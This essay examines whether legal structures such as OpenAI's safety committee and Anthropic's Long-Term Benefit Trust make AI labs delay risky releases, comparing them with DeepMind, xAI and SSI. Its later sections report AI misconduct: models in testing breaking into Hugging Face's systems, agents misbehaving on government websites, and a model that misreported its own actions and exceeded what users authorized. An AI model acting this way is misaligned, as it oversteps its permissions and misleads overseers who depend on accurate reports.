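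OpenAI's new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate. Stokel-Walker reports that the review found Altman's firing was prompted by a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, and Altman was running the company again by then, so some skepticism is reasonable. But Emmett Shear, briefly interim chief executive during the crisis, had already said that the board did not remove Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

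In May 2024 Toner, one of the former directors, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter. The same month, she and McCauley, another former director, argued in *The Economist* that AI companies can't reliably govern themselves under the pressure of profit.

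If Toner is right, trust and safety are harder to separate than the review's finding suggests, because directors who can't trust what they're told about safety testing can't judge whether a model is safe to launch. Her story about ChatGPT bears most directly on releases, since a board can't stop a launch it hasn't heard about. OpenAI's managers could reply that they saw ChatGPT as a modest research preview and didn't expect it to become famous.

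Still, the case is weak evidence about releases. The directors didn't block a model that Altman wanted to launch, and nobody knows whether a successor would have launched fewer models. It does show that people without board votes could defeat a board that had used its strongest legal power against a founder.

### What is known about OpenAI's safety committee

The directors who took over after the crisis set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in 2024. The committee can halt a release, which is the closest any lab comes to the veto in the earlier examples. Its chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for a delay until the company met certain conditions. He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential.

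That answer leaves both possibilities open. If the committee asked for three more weeks of testing and management agreed, the public would see an ordinary launch, with no sign that OpenAI had delayed it. A flat refusal would be harder to hide, particularly if customers were expecting the model. Outsiders are therefore most likely to learn of the disputes that management fought hardest, and may never hear about the committee's easy wins.

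### The trust's record at Anthropic

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has used its power to choose directors. When two of the original trustees left in January 2026, Anthropic (2026) credited them with helping to appoint Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. The trust later chose Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. Hastings is now the lead independent director, according to KSL.

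But the trust was slow to take up its full power. Time reported in May 2024 that the trust would choose three of five directors by that November. It didn't have a majority until Narasimhan joined the board, more than a year after November 2024, and it lost that majority when Kreps resigned. Anthropic had promised in 2023 only that the trust would elect a majority within four years, and it kept that promise early. Trustees worried about the company's leaders would have had good reason to move faster.

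The trust has had trouble filling its own seats too.

| Date | Change at the trust |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Anthropic's board chooses the first five trustees |
| May 2024 | The trust elects its first director, Kreps |
| January 2026 | Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson leave; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joins |
| May 2026 | Kreps resigns and the trust loses its majority on the board |
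| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke joins |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves to become an Anthropic executive |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins, leaving one seat vacant |

Cuéllar's departure is the most awkward case. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that Cuéllar became the company's first chief global affairs officer after about seven months as a trustee. Barring trustees from owning Anthropic stock achieves less if they can hope for a senior job at the company, where executives are normally paid partly in stock. There is no evidence that this prospect affected anything Cuéllar did on the trust, and Anthropic may have hired him because it had come to respect him. But a body meant to oppose management when necessary should probably have a rule about how soon its members can join management.

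The trust's control of the board has even weakened a usual check on founders. KSL explains that Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules because the trust elects most of its directors. Such companies don't need a fully independent committee for director nominations and corporate governance, and Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

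Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to brief trustees regularly on training, tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards. After the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report, they must also send it to the trustees, along with the criticism it received inside the company. These reports come out every three to six months rather than with every model. Under the previous version of the policy, trustees received the reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before the company went ahead with a release. Trustees can still use information that arrives after a decision when they choose directors, but it is much less useful for stopping a launch.

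No trustee is known to have publicly objected to an Anthropic release. The departing trustees praised the company's leaders. Bahl, for example, was impressed by how seriously they took safety. Trustees are also supposed to advise the leadership on critical decisions, so they may have objected privately and either got what they wanted or been ignored.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 is the best available test of what the overseers would defend. The policy, first published in September 2023, tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. Anthropic promised to stop developing and deploying stronger models if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. Williams and Freund recall in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, their analysis for the research organization GovAI, that Anthropic told the public it would neither train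 nor release a model capable of catastrophic damage unless it had adequate protection in place.

Anthropic's promise had an exception. In the first version, the company could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was racing towards catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, allowed weaker safeguards if any rival was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. This condition was much easier to meet, but it was in a footnote, and many readers still thought the promise was firm.

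Version 3.0 dropped the language that implied a pause. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but moved the hardest future ones, such as protecting its models from theft by foreign governments, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards it could relax if rivals were lax, but now starts with looser ones and will tighten them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

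The company added some new duties in exchange. It now publishes Risk Reports, which explain why it thinks going ahead is justified, and a list of safety goals that it grades itself against. It also promised to delay development and deployment as needed if it had a clear lead with a model able to automate AI research, which is when a pause would hurt the company least.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change when it announced the new version. It said its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Governments had also done less than it hoped. Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, and if the more careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace of development.

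A further reason was that the old rules gave the company an incentive not to find danger, since declaring that a model had passed a threshold would trigger enormous burdens. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the next threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that it was getting harder to rule this out with confidence. Version 3.0 then removed that threshold, along with the duty to make a detailed safety case once a model reached it. This can be read as an honest repair of a bad incentive, or as the company removing a threshold just before it had to admit crossing it. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

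Zvi Mowshowitz, the newsletter writer, concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will instead rely on arguments it finds reasonable. He adds that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. The policy's history gives him some support. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late, then lengthened the permitted interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, it narrowed a security standard it was about to bring into force so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

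Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in an online post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One commenter there wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another objected that the policy never really established when Anthropic would pause, because its leaders could change the policy if they didn't think pausing was a good idea. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically. A third commenter was astonished that so few people had brought up money, given how much the Amodei family, which Karnofsky has married into, stood to gain from the share offering.

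Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would break. They also suggested that Anthropic could easily improve the policy by requiring the board's approval before deploying any model above a certain level of capability. This would have given the overseers a regular say in releases.

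Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with the LTBT". The trustees were therefore entitled to advise on dropping the promise, but the policy did not require their consent. The trust had only three members, Neil Shah, Richard Fontaine and Cuéllar, and Cuéllar had joined just five weeks earlier. None of them was an AI safety researcher.

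So Anthropic's leaders proposed removing the most important public limit on their own releases, and the overseers did not prevent its removal. This counts against the constraint explanation, but less than it might seem, because overseers who cared a great deal about harm could have agreed with the change. In the earlier example, overseers who gave harm a weight of 3 blocked a launch with a gain of 10 and an expected harm of 4. Suppose they come to believe that rivals will cause 1 of those 4 units of harm whatever Anthropic does. They then count 3 × 3 = 9 against the gain of 10 and allow the launch, even though they care about harm as much as before.

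The trust gained somewhat more power from the episode. Version 3.0 required its approval for cases that rest on this argument about rivals. In April 2026, version 3.2 let the trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewers. Trustees may have demanded these rights in return for their support, which would be a sign of influence, or the company may have offered them to quiet its critics.

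Anthropic wrote in the July version that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause and careless ones don't, had not yet arisen. The company gave up the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and launching a model, so nobody can now know whether the board and the trustees would have enforced it.

The old policy did affect Anthropic's conduct. Anthropic says it led the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which it put into use in May 2025. No overseer had to block anything. But the company's legal form probably wasn't the reason, since Google DeepMind, part of an ordinary for-profit company, adopted a broadly similar policy within months of Anthropic's.

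### How to read a record without vetoes

When overseers have no known vetoes, it may be because they would approve almost anything, or because leaders avoid proposing what they expect the overseers to refuse. The legal form works best in the second case, but both would produce almost the same public record.

The records would not be quite identical, because leaders sometimes guess wrong about what their overseers will accept. Suppose an outsider starts out thinking the two readings equally likely, and a lab then makes ten risky launches with no reported veto. If the overseers are idle, this was certain to happen. If leaders fear a veto but misjudge the overseers once in every ten launches, the chance of ten launches without a mistake is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. The probability that the overseers are idle rises from 50% to

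$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.35} \approx 74\%$$

The answer depends on how well leaders know their overseers and on how many refusals become public.

| How often leaders misjudge | Refusals that become public | Chance of no reported veto if leaders fear one | Probability that overseers are idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 launch in 10 | All | 35% | 74% |
| 1 launch in 10 | Half | 60% | 63% |
| 1 launch in 100 | All | 90% | 53% |

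The invented numbers suggest that silence should make an outsider only slightly more suspicious of the overseers while their meetings are secret, but that it should count for more as risky launches accumulate. A third possibility is that the overseers would refuse a bad launch but have always agreed with the leaders, in which case the legal form has changed nothing so far.

Starting at 50% may be too generous. In the discussion of *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, one commenter argued that people should expect such arrangements to be mediocre until they see a good deal of evidence otherwise, especially in extreme cases. The commenter accepted that the evidence might be hard to publish, but didn't think this was a reason to give anyone the benefit of the doubt. That seems right for outsiders deciding how much to rely on a trust. It is less helpful for working out what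 has happened inside one, because confidentiality binds useful and useless overseers equally.

Board minutes would help if they showed a plan before and after the overseers discussed it. Minutes that record only that the directors received a briefing and approved it would fit either reading, and lawyers often write them that way on purpose. A chief executive who has sounded out the directors by phone will also bring a plan they already like.

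Early drafts of launch plans would be better evidence if they showed managers cutting a launch back because of the trust or the SSC. But if managers changed a plan after their own safety staff warned them, and before anyone thought about the overseers, that would point to the leaders' own caution.

People who were present could also testify. Musk's lawsuit made OpenAI's early emails public, and another suit could do the same for more recent ones. Anthropic has made some testimony easier. Under its current policy, at least 200 employees see the complete Risk Reports, and the company can't use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. Those employees could reveal that a launch plan changed, though few would know what a trustee had said about it. Cuéllar, who was a trustee during the rewrite and has been an executive since August, would know more than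 most.

The vacancy that Kreps left on the board offers one test that doesn't rely on anyone's account. If leaders had been holding back for fear of the trust's directors, their launch plans should have become bolder while those directors lacked a majority. But the trustees could have filled the seat at any time, and the US government was restricting some of Anthropic's models that summer, which would have hidden much of the difference.

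## Labs where the founders' beliefs and the legal form point different ways

The founders of Anthropic and OpenAI said they feared AI and also chose mission-bound legal forms, so either factor could explain any caution at those labs. Google DeepMind, xAI and Safe Superintelligence (SSI) offer a better test because each has a founder who worried publicly about AI, but none is known to have a mission-bound form today. If founders' beliefs are enough to produce caution, these three labs should hold back risky models about as readily as Anthropic and OpenAI. If caution depends on the legal form, they should do so less readily.

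### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's three founders were worried about AI long before they had a product to sell. One of them, Shane Legg, told an interviewer in 2011 that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century. Google bought the lab for $400 million in 2014 and, Sifted reports, let it operate largely independently for years.

DeepMind's founders wanted their independence from Google in writing. Singh (2021), summarizing a Wall Street Journal report in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, writes that they proposed several arrangements to Google, including a partial spinout and a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use. According to an article carried by techyes, the founders argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build. Google ended the talks in April 2021, after several years. Instead, an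 ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

The episode supports half of the selection explanation, because founders who feared AI did try to get a mission-bound form. It is also close to a natural experiment. Economists who study popular schools compare children who won a place by lottery with children who applied and lost, since both groups had parents keen enough to apply. DeepMind is like an applicant that lost, because its founders were still worried about AI when their owner refused them the form.

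But a school lottery changes only which school a child attends, while Google's refusal both denied DeepMind a new legal form and left Google's executives with the final say over the lab's models. If DeepMind now launches something its founders would rather have delayed, they may have lacked the power to stop it. Founders' beliefs can't affect releases unless the founders have some control, and a legal form is one way to give them that control.

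### Google's unreleased chatbot

Google held back its own chatbot, though it had no mission-bound legal form and DeepMind's founders did not make the decision. Other Google researchers had built LaMDA, a conversational language model, well before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and gained a million users within days. At a Google staff meeting that December, one popular question was whether the company had missed an opportunity, since it had had LaMDA "for a while" (Newsio, 2022).

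Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, and Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, said that Google had technology similar to ChatGPT's but that mistakes would hurt Google more, because people have to trust its answers. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* adds that they wanted to move "conservatively" because of the company's size and the "reputational risk".

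This counts as release caution, since Google kept a working model from the public and gave a rival a head start. But the danger Pichai and Dean described was largely to Google itself, which had billions of search users and much more reputation to lose than a newcomer like OpenAI.

A company that worries mainly about its reputation has less reason to delay a launch over harms its users might never learn about. Users notice when a search company gives them a wrong answer, and they know whom to blame, but they might never find out that a chatbot had helped someone plan a poisoning.

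Google's caution also didn't last. By February 2023 the company was demonstrating Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA. Mollman (2023) describes the demonstration as "demoralizing". Staff questioned Pichai about the company's plans at another meeting in early March. LaMDA's tendency to make things up can't have disappeared in two months, but the disadvantages of waiting had grown sharply. Google's leaders may have cared about harm as much as before and launched because there was more to gain.

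In April 2023 Google announced that it would merge DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI lab, and Sifted describes the purpose as winning the AI race. Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, took charge of the combined lab. TBPN Digest (2026), which summarizes an interview with Hassabis's biographer Sebastian Mallaby, reports that Hassabis responded to ChatGPT by saying "This is war". He has also told Mallaby that building Gemini, Google's main family of models, no longer distracts from his research. These accounts are secondhand, but they make it harder to describe DeepMind's founders as cautious people whom Google overruled, since at least one of them came to lead Google's effort in the race.

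Hassabis may think a careful lab in the lead is the best protection against a careless one. He has said he would support a pause in developing the most advanced AI, but according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), such offers from the leading labs all depend on their rivals stopping too. It is unclear whether anyone at DeepMind could halt a release without its executives' agreement. The nonprofit-style structure the founders wanted might have created a body with that power.

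### xAI and the value of a founder's warnings

Elon Musk has warned about AI for years, and nobody at xAI could have stopped him from acting on those warnings. In March 2023 he signed a Future of Life Institute open letter asking labs to pause training of the most powerful models for at least six months. The same month, xAI was incorporated in Nevada as an ordinary for-profit company.

xAI's year as a benefit corporation began a month later. Its stated purpose was "a material positive impact on society and the environment", which is not specific to AI. The Future of Life Institute found that after xAI gave up the status in May 2024, it still described itself as a benefit corporation when it went to court against OpenAI that November, and again in May 2025.

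Losing benefit corporation status probably made little practical difference to xAI. Nevada requires benefit corporations to file annual benefit reports, but Musk controlled the lab both before and after the change. Safety ratings can't show whether the change mattered, because the institute's twice-yearly index was only in its fourth edition in July 2026 and has no scores from before May 2024. xAI still ranked fourth in the December 2025 edition, which Fortune (2025) covered. It fell to seventh in the next edition, two years after it changed its legal form and a few months after SpaceX bought it.

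The experts who graded xAI for the latest edition of the index found "gaping holes" in its safety testing. xAI had no data on whether its models could help automate AI research, and had made only weak attempts to draw out their most dangerous abilities. It has published a safety framework with danger thresholds, but has no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a release decision, and the framework doesn't establish who makes or checks that decision. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and for the first time since the index began, xAI did not return its survey.

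Evidence from before xAI existed suggests that Musk was worried about AI. He was warning about it when he gave money to OpenAI, then a nonprofit that could pay him no return. If a founder with those worries can run one of the least careful labs, fear of AI isn't enough to make a lab cautious.

A defender of the selection explanation could argue from Musk's earlier choices that he mainly feared the wrong people would build AI first. He helped start OpenAI partly to keep Google from having AI to itself, and in 2017 he demanded control of it. Someone with that fear has a reason to build AI quickly and to keep control of the company that builds it, as Musk has done. This is a better defense than replying that Musk was never really afraid, which is circular if the only evidence for it is xAI's conduct.

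I find that reading more convincing than the idea that beliefs don't matter, but it limits the selection explanation to founders who fear what their own models might do. Those founders are harder to identify from speeches. Musk's control of xAI, like Mark Zuckerberg's of Meta, ensures only that one person's views set release policy.

Unreliable statements also make legal forms look more effective than they are. Suppose that in the earlier example of 20 labs, all the founders gave the same speeches about the dangers of AI. A researcher who compared only labs whose founders sounded equally worried would still find the whole 24-point gap, and might think that founders' beliefs had been ruled out as its cause. Comparing Anthropic with xAI has this problem, because it matches the founders on what they said.

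### Safe Superintelligence's plan to release nothing

Ilya Sutskever made a stronger public commitment than any other founder. In June 2024, a few weeks after leaving OpenAI, he announced SSI with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy (Hetzner, 2024). He told Bloomberg that its first product would be safe superintelligence and that "it will not do anything else up until then" (quoted in GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*). He expected this to protect the company from the pressures of selling products.

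Nothing known about SSI's legal form would hold Sutskever to that plan. The lab started as an ordinary company and is not known to have added a trust, a nonprofit parent or PBC status since. The plan has depended on him and on patient investors. According to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, investors have put in about $8 billion, including $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia in July 2026. In June 2025, SSI reportedly turned down Meta's offer to buy it, and Gross then left for Meta. Refusing to sell is better evidence of commitment than a mission statement, although an ambitious founder who expected SSI to become far more valuable would have refused too.

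Sutskever has since softened the plan. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he said even a lab heading straight for superintelligence would release it gradually. He said SSI might release something earlier because progress could take a long time and because people may need to see powerful AI in use before they can prepare for it.

Rumors of a launch followed in August 2026. The investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model that month, according to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in SSI, said he had just been given access to what would be the year's most important new model, but he didn't say whose it was. SSI has still released nothing, and in the autumn FutureSearch put the chance of it releasing or announcing anything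 by the end of 2026 at 8%. But Sutskever no longer rules out a release before superintelligence.

SSI shows that a founder can keep an ordinary company from releasing a product for more than two years, which counts against the view that only a company with a mission-bound legal form can resist investors. But nobody outside SSI knows whether Sutskever has had to resist much investor pressure, because the company may not have had a finished model worth selling. The pressure is probably growing. FutureSearch expects SSI to find it very hard to stay silent while trying to keep talented staff and justify the large investments it has received.

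If SSI launches something in 2027, it will be hard to tell why. Sutskever could say that gradual release is safer, and investors who wanted revenue would have no reason to disagree.

### What safety ratings can and can't test

The Future of Life Institute's index rates labs' conduct, so it could make these comparisons less dependent on anecdotes. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts considered 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to June 3. The overall score is the average of the six area grades. The index covers nine companies, but SSI isn't one of them.

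| Lab | Legal form | Overall | Governance and Accountability | Risk Assessment | Current Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | C+ (2.66) | B | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | C (2.28) | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Ordinary for-profit | C (2.01) | C- | C+ | C |
| Meta | Ordinary for-profit | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ | D- |
| xAI | Ordinary for-profit | F (0.65) | F | D- | F |

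The two mission-bound labs have the highest overall scores, but this can't show that their legal forms improve their conduct, because the experts give credit for the forms themselves. One of the four indicators under Governance and Accountability is whether a company's legal setup includes enforceable commitments to put safety before profit, so a lab could raise its score by creating a trust and changing nothing else.

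The effect isn't trivial. On the index's scale a B is worth 3.0 and a C- is worth 1.7, so Anthropic leads DeepMind by 1.3 in this area. Dividing by the six areas gives

$$\frac{3.0 - 1.7}{6} \approx 0.22$$

which is about a third of Anthropic's overall lead of 0.65. Legal form accounts for only part of that third, since the other three indicators concern whistleblowing. The experts weigh the indicators as they see fit, so nobody can work out exactly how much.

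*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the risk-management nonprofit SaferAI, has a similar problem. It scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. One of the study's four parts is risk governance, which includes board oversight, audits and clear responsibility for decisions. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, while the median company scored zero.

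This is credit for governance more than for legal form, because an ordinary company could also appoint a risk executive. But it still rewards a lab for having overseers, whether or not they ever change a decision. Even without the governance part, the study wouldn't test conduct, because Stelling and colleagues rated what companies had written, and they warn that practice may differ. The other three parts could help test whether mission-bound labs make stronger promises, but not whether they keep them. Anthropic's 34% also predates February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause.

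The two ratings also don't independently confirm each other, because the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the part of the index that covers safety frameworks.

The index's Risk Assessment grade is more useful because it covers tests that labs have carried out. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all get a C+. The three ordinary companies in the table range from C+ to D-, so grades differ more among labs with the same legal form than between DeepMind and the two mission-bound labs. That is what one would expect if something other than legal form decided how carefully labs test.

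This evidence isn't conclusive. Labs with the same letter grade can still differ, and the institute's reviewers rated DeepMind's reports as slightly less detailed than those of the other two. A lab can also test a model thoroughly without delaying it when the results are bad. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that its own staff were already using a model widely before outsiders finished some of their tests.

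The Current Harms grade depends partly on models' benchmark results and on recorded incidents. Anthropic does best, but OpenAI and DeepMind get the same grade. The grade also covers matters such as watermarks and military contracts, which have little to do with whether a lab should have launched a model.

One Risk Assessment indicator, whether independent experts get meaningful access to a model before the public does, is especially close to release caution. It has no published score of its own because the graders score whole areas. A better test would score it separately and hide each lab's name from the graders, since someone who knows that Anthropic has a trust may read its test reports more generously. The institute also depends mostly on what companies disclose, and says it is hard to tell a secretive lab from a careless one.

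The index also found, independently of its grades, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the same. Anthropic has a trust, OpenAI has a nonprofit parent, and the other two are ordinary companies. Their legal forms may have mattered elsewhere, but they didn't prevent this retreat, and competition seems a likelier cause than anything in the charters.

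### Too few labs to compare

There are very few labs to compare, even with a perfect measure of conduct. Anthropic and OpenAI hold the top two places among the five rated labs in the table. If legal form had no effect on the ranking and every order were equally likely, two particular labs would take the top two places, in either order, one time in ten. The result is suggestive at best, and the calculation assumes that the labs differ only by luck.

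The labs differ in many ways besides their founders' beliefs and legal form. Google could pay for years of delay out of its search profits, while Anthropic and OpenAI need revenue from their models. A company with billions of users has more to lose from an embarrassing chatbot than a startup does. Labs also have to decide whether to hold back a dangerous model only if they can build one. A lab that is a year behind may release everything it makes and do little harm, while a leading lab may look more cautious only because it has had to make that decision more often.

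Suppose a researcher tried to explain the conduct of the six main labs by their founders' beliefs, legal form, size, market position and technical ability. The explanation would use six adjustable numbers, one for the starting level and one for the effect of each factor. With as many numbers as labs, the researcher could generally fit the labs' records perfectly, even if the records were invented.

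Nobody has put a strong trust or nonprofit parent over a leading lab whose founders thought AI was fairly safe. Such a lab would be the most informative case, because if it held back risky models against its founders' wishes, their beliefs couldn't explain it. If the selection explanation is right, labs like this will be rare.

Labs also copy each other, which can hide a real effect. If a trust pushed one lab to test its models more carefully and its rivals then did the same to keep up, they would all get similar grades. Following one lab over several years avoids some of these difficulties, because many of its leaders stay the same while its legal form, rivals and models change.

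## How OpenAI and Anthropic changed their release decisions over time

Dario Amodei has led Anthropic since 2021, and Sam Altman has led OpenAI since 2019 apart from a few days in November 2023. If either lab became more cautious while the same person ran it, its founders' original worries can't easily explain the change.

Suppose OpenAI held back 10% of its risky models before its change of legal form in 2025 and 40% afterwards (invented figures). The new form might explain all 30 points, or something else that changed in the same period might. A second lab can help. If another lab kept its form and still went from 20% to 45%, then 25 points probably came from something that affected both labs, which leaves 5 for OpenAI's new form. Economists call this method difference in differences:

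$$(40 - 10) - (45 - 20) = 5$$

The method assumes that both labs would have changed by the same amount if neither had changed its legal form. That is hard to defend here because other things change too. Cautious colleagues leave, products change, and a chief executive may fear AI more after the lab's own model breaks into another company. Anthropic is also an imperfect comparison for OpenAI because in 2026 its trust gained and lost a majority of the board and its founders acquired their Class F share. Neither lab has made enough comparable decisions to calculate meaningful percentages, so the evidence is mostly the timing of release decisions relative to changes in legal form.

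### OpenAI from GPT-2 to the 2025 reorganization

In February 2019, when OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit, it announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. OpenAI withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It first released a version about a twelfth of the size, then two larger ones, and finally the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

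The decision to stage GPT-2's release seems to have come from OpenAI's staff and managers, not from a board overruling them. Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, and Jack Clark, its policy director, defended the decision in public. OpenAI lost little by waiting because it had no product to sell. It added its for-profit business in March, a month into the staged release, but continued the staging.

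OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 much less formally. The nonprofit's board still controlled the company, but management decided to release it, and Helen Toner says the directors found out on Twitter. The New York Times later reported that executives had hurried because they worried a rival would release a chatbot first.

OpenAI seems to have become less careful after it took investors' money, as the constraint explanation would predict. The selection explanation can also account for the change, because some of the people behind the cautious GPT-2 decision had left by then. Amodei and Clark had gone to start Anthropic, while Altman and Greg Brockman stayed.

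OpenAI was also holding back a stronger model at the time. It had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent months testing and adjusting it before releasing it in March 2023. The same managers, under the same board, rushed out ChatGPT but held GPT-4 back. ChatGPT used technology similar to what OpenAI already sold to software developers, while GPT-4 was a large step forward. That difference explains the two decisions better than anything in OpenAI's charter.

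In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to examine new models, when they had once had months. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had gained the power to halt releases about half a year earlier. Management evidently sped up anyway, although the committee may have thought the shorter tests were good enough.

OpenAI's October 2025 reorganization created pressure both to release models and to hold them back. It gave investors ordinary shares in place of capped returns, while the attorneys general made the SSC's powers harder to withdraw. If the new legal form alone had made OpenAI more cautious, signs of this might have appeared at the next few launches. OpenAI's first big voluntary slowdown came after a break-in, about nine months after the reorganization.

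### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models still in testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided case by case which work could resume.

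On August 7, OpenAI concluded that another model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework requires safeguards during development as well as at release. OpenAI slowed Astra's release. This may be the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically over cyber risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

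OpenAI then disclosed on August 18 that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. Its largest planned such run was still on hold. A training pause can delay later launches, but it isn't release caution as defined here because the model is unfinished. Altman said this pause would delay later launches, though he still expected to launch a new model soon, according to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*.

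OpenAI released that model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in the same period Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making AI systems behave as their makers intend) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". His best argument for continuing, which Willison (2026) quotes, was that the world will need powerful AI to defend itself against other AI. He added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

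OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models again on September 25. Slashdot's *After Dozens of Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI Pauses Model Training* (2026) quotes a report that the decision came hours after the company disclosed that its AI agents had misbehaved while searching federal government websites. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

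Three days later OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*, reports that the company had planned to launch it in October. The model had got worse on two safety tests. It didn't always report accurately what it had done, and it sometimes went further with a task than the user had authorized.

**Who decided.** OpenAI's management explained the delay publicly. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The article traces the delay to concerns that the company's researchers raised. This fits OpenAI's normal release procedure.

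Neither account gives the SSC any part in the decision. The committee works in private, so it may have asked for the delay or heard about it afterwards. But a model failed its tests and managers listened to the people who ran them, which could have happened at a lab with no such committee. Managers might have listened partly because they expected the committee to block the launch otherwise, but no testimony or document supports this.

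OpenAI said its new security measures had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The known amounts are modest. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI's revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $74 million a day, so $15 million is about five hours' revenue. The new monitoring is a continuing expense and uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

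Lost sales could easily cost more than either. If holding back GPT-6.1 Astra reduced OpenAI's revenue by 5% for six weeks (an invented figure), the loss would be about $155 million. A delay also risked further disappointing OpenAI's investors. 刘 reports that some were already unhappy that its revenue was growing much more slowly than Anthropic's and that its quarterly operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion.

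OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after holding back GPT-6.1, and the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it second among all models. Customers got a new flagship between two and seven weeks later than planned. A lab gives up less by skipping a version when the next one is almost ready. OpenAI presumably judged that GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 had missed, but outsiders can't tell whether the standard stayed the same.

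### Anthropic's held-back models

Anthropic's first known decision to hold back a model came before it had a trust. It wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic released Claude publicly in March 2023, after the best models on the market had become nearly as good. The delay was probably expensive, because it left OpenAI free to create the market for chatbots.

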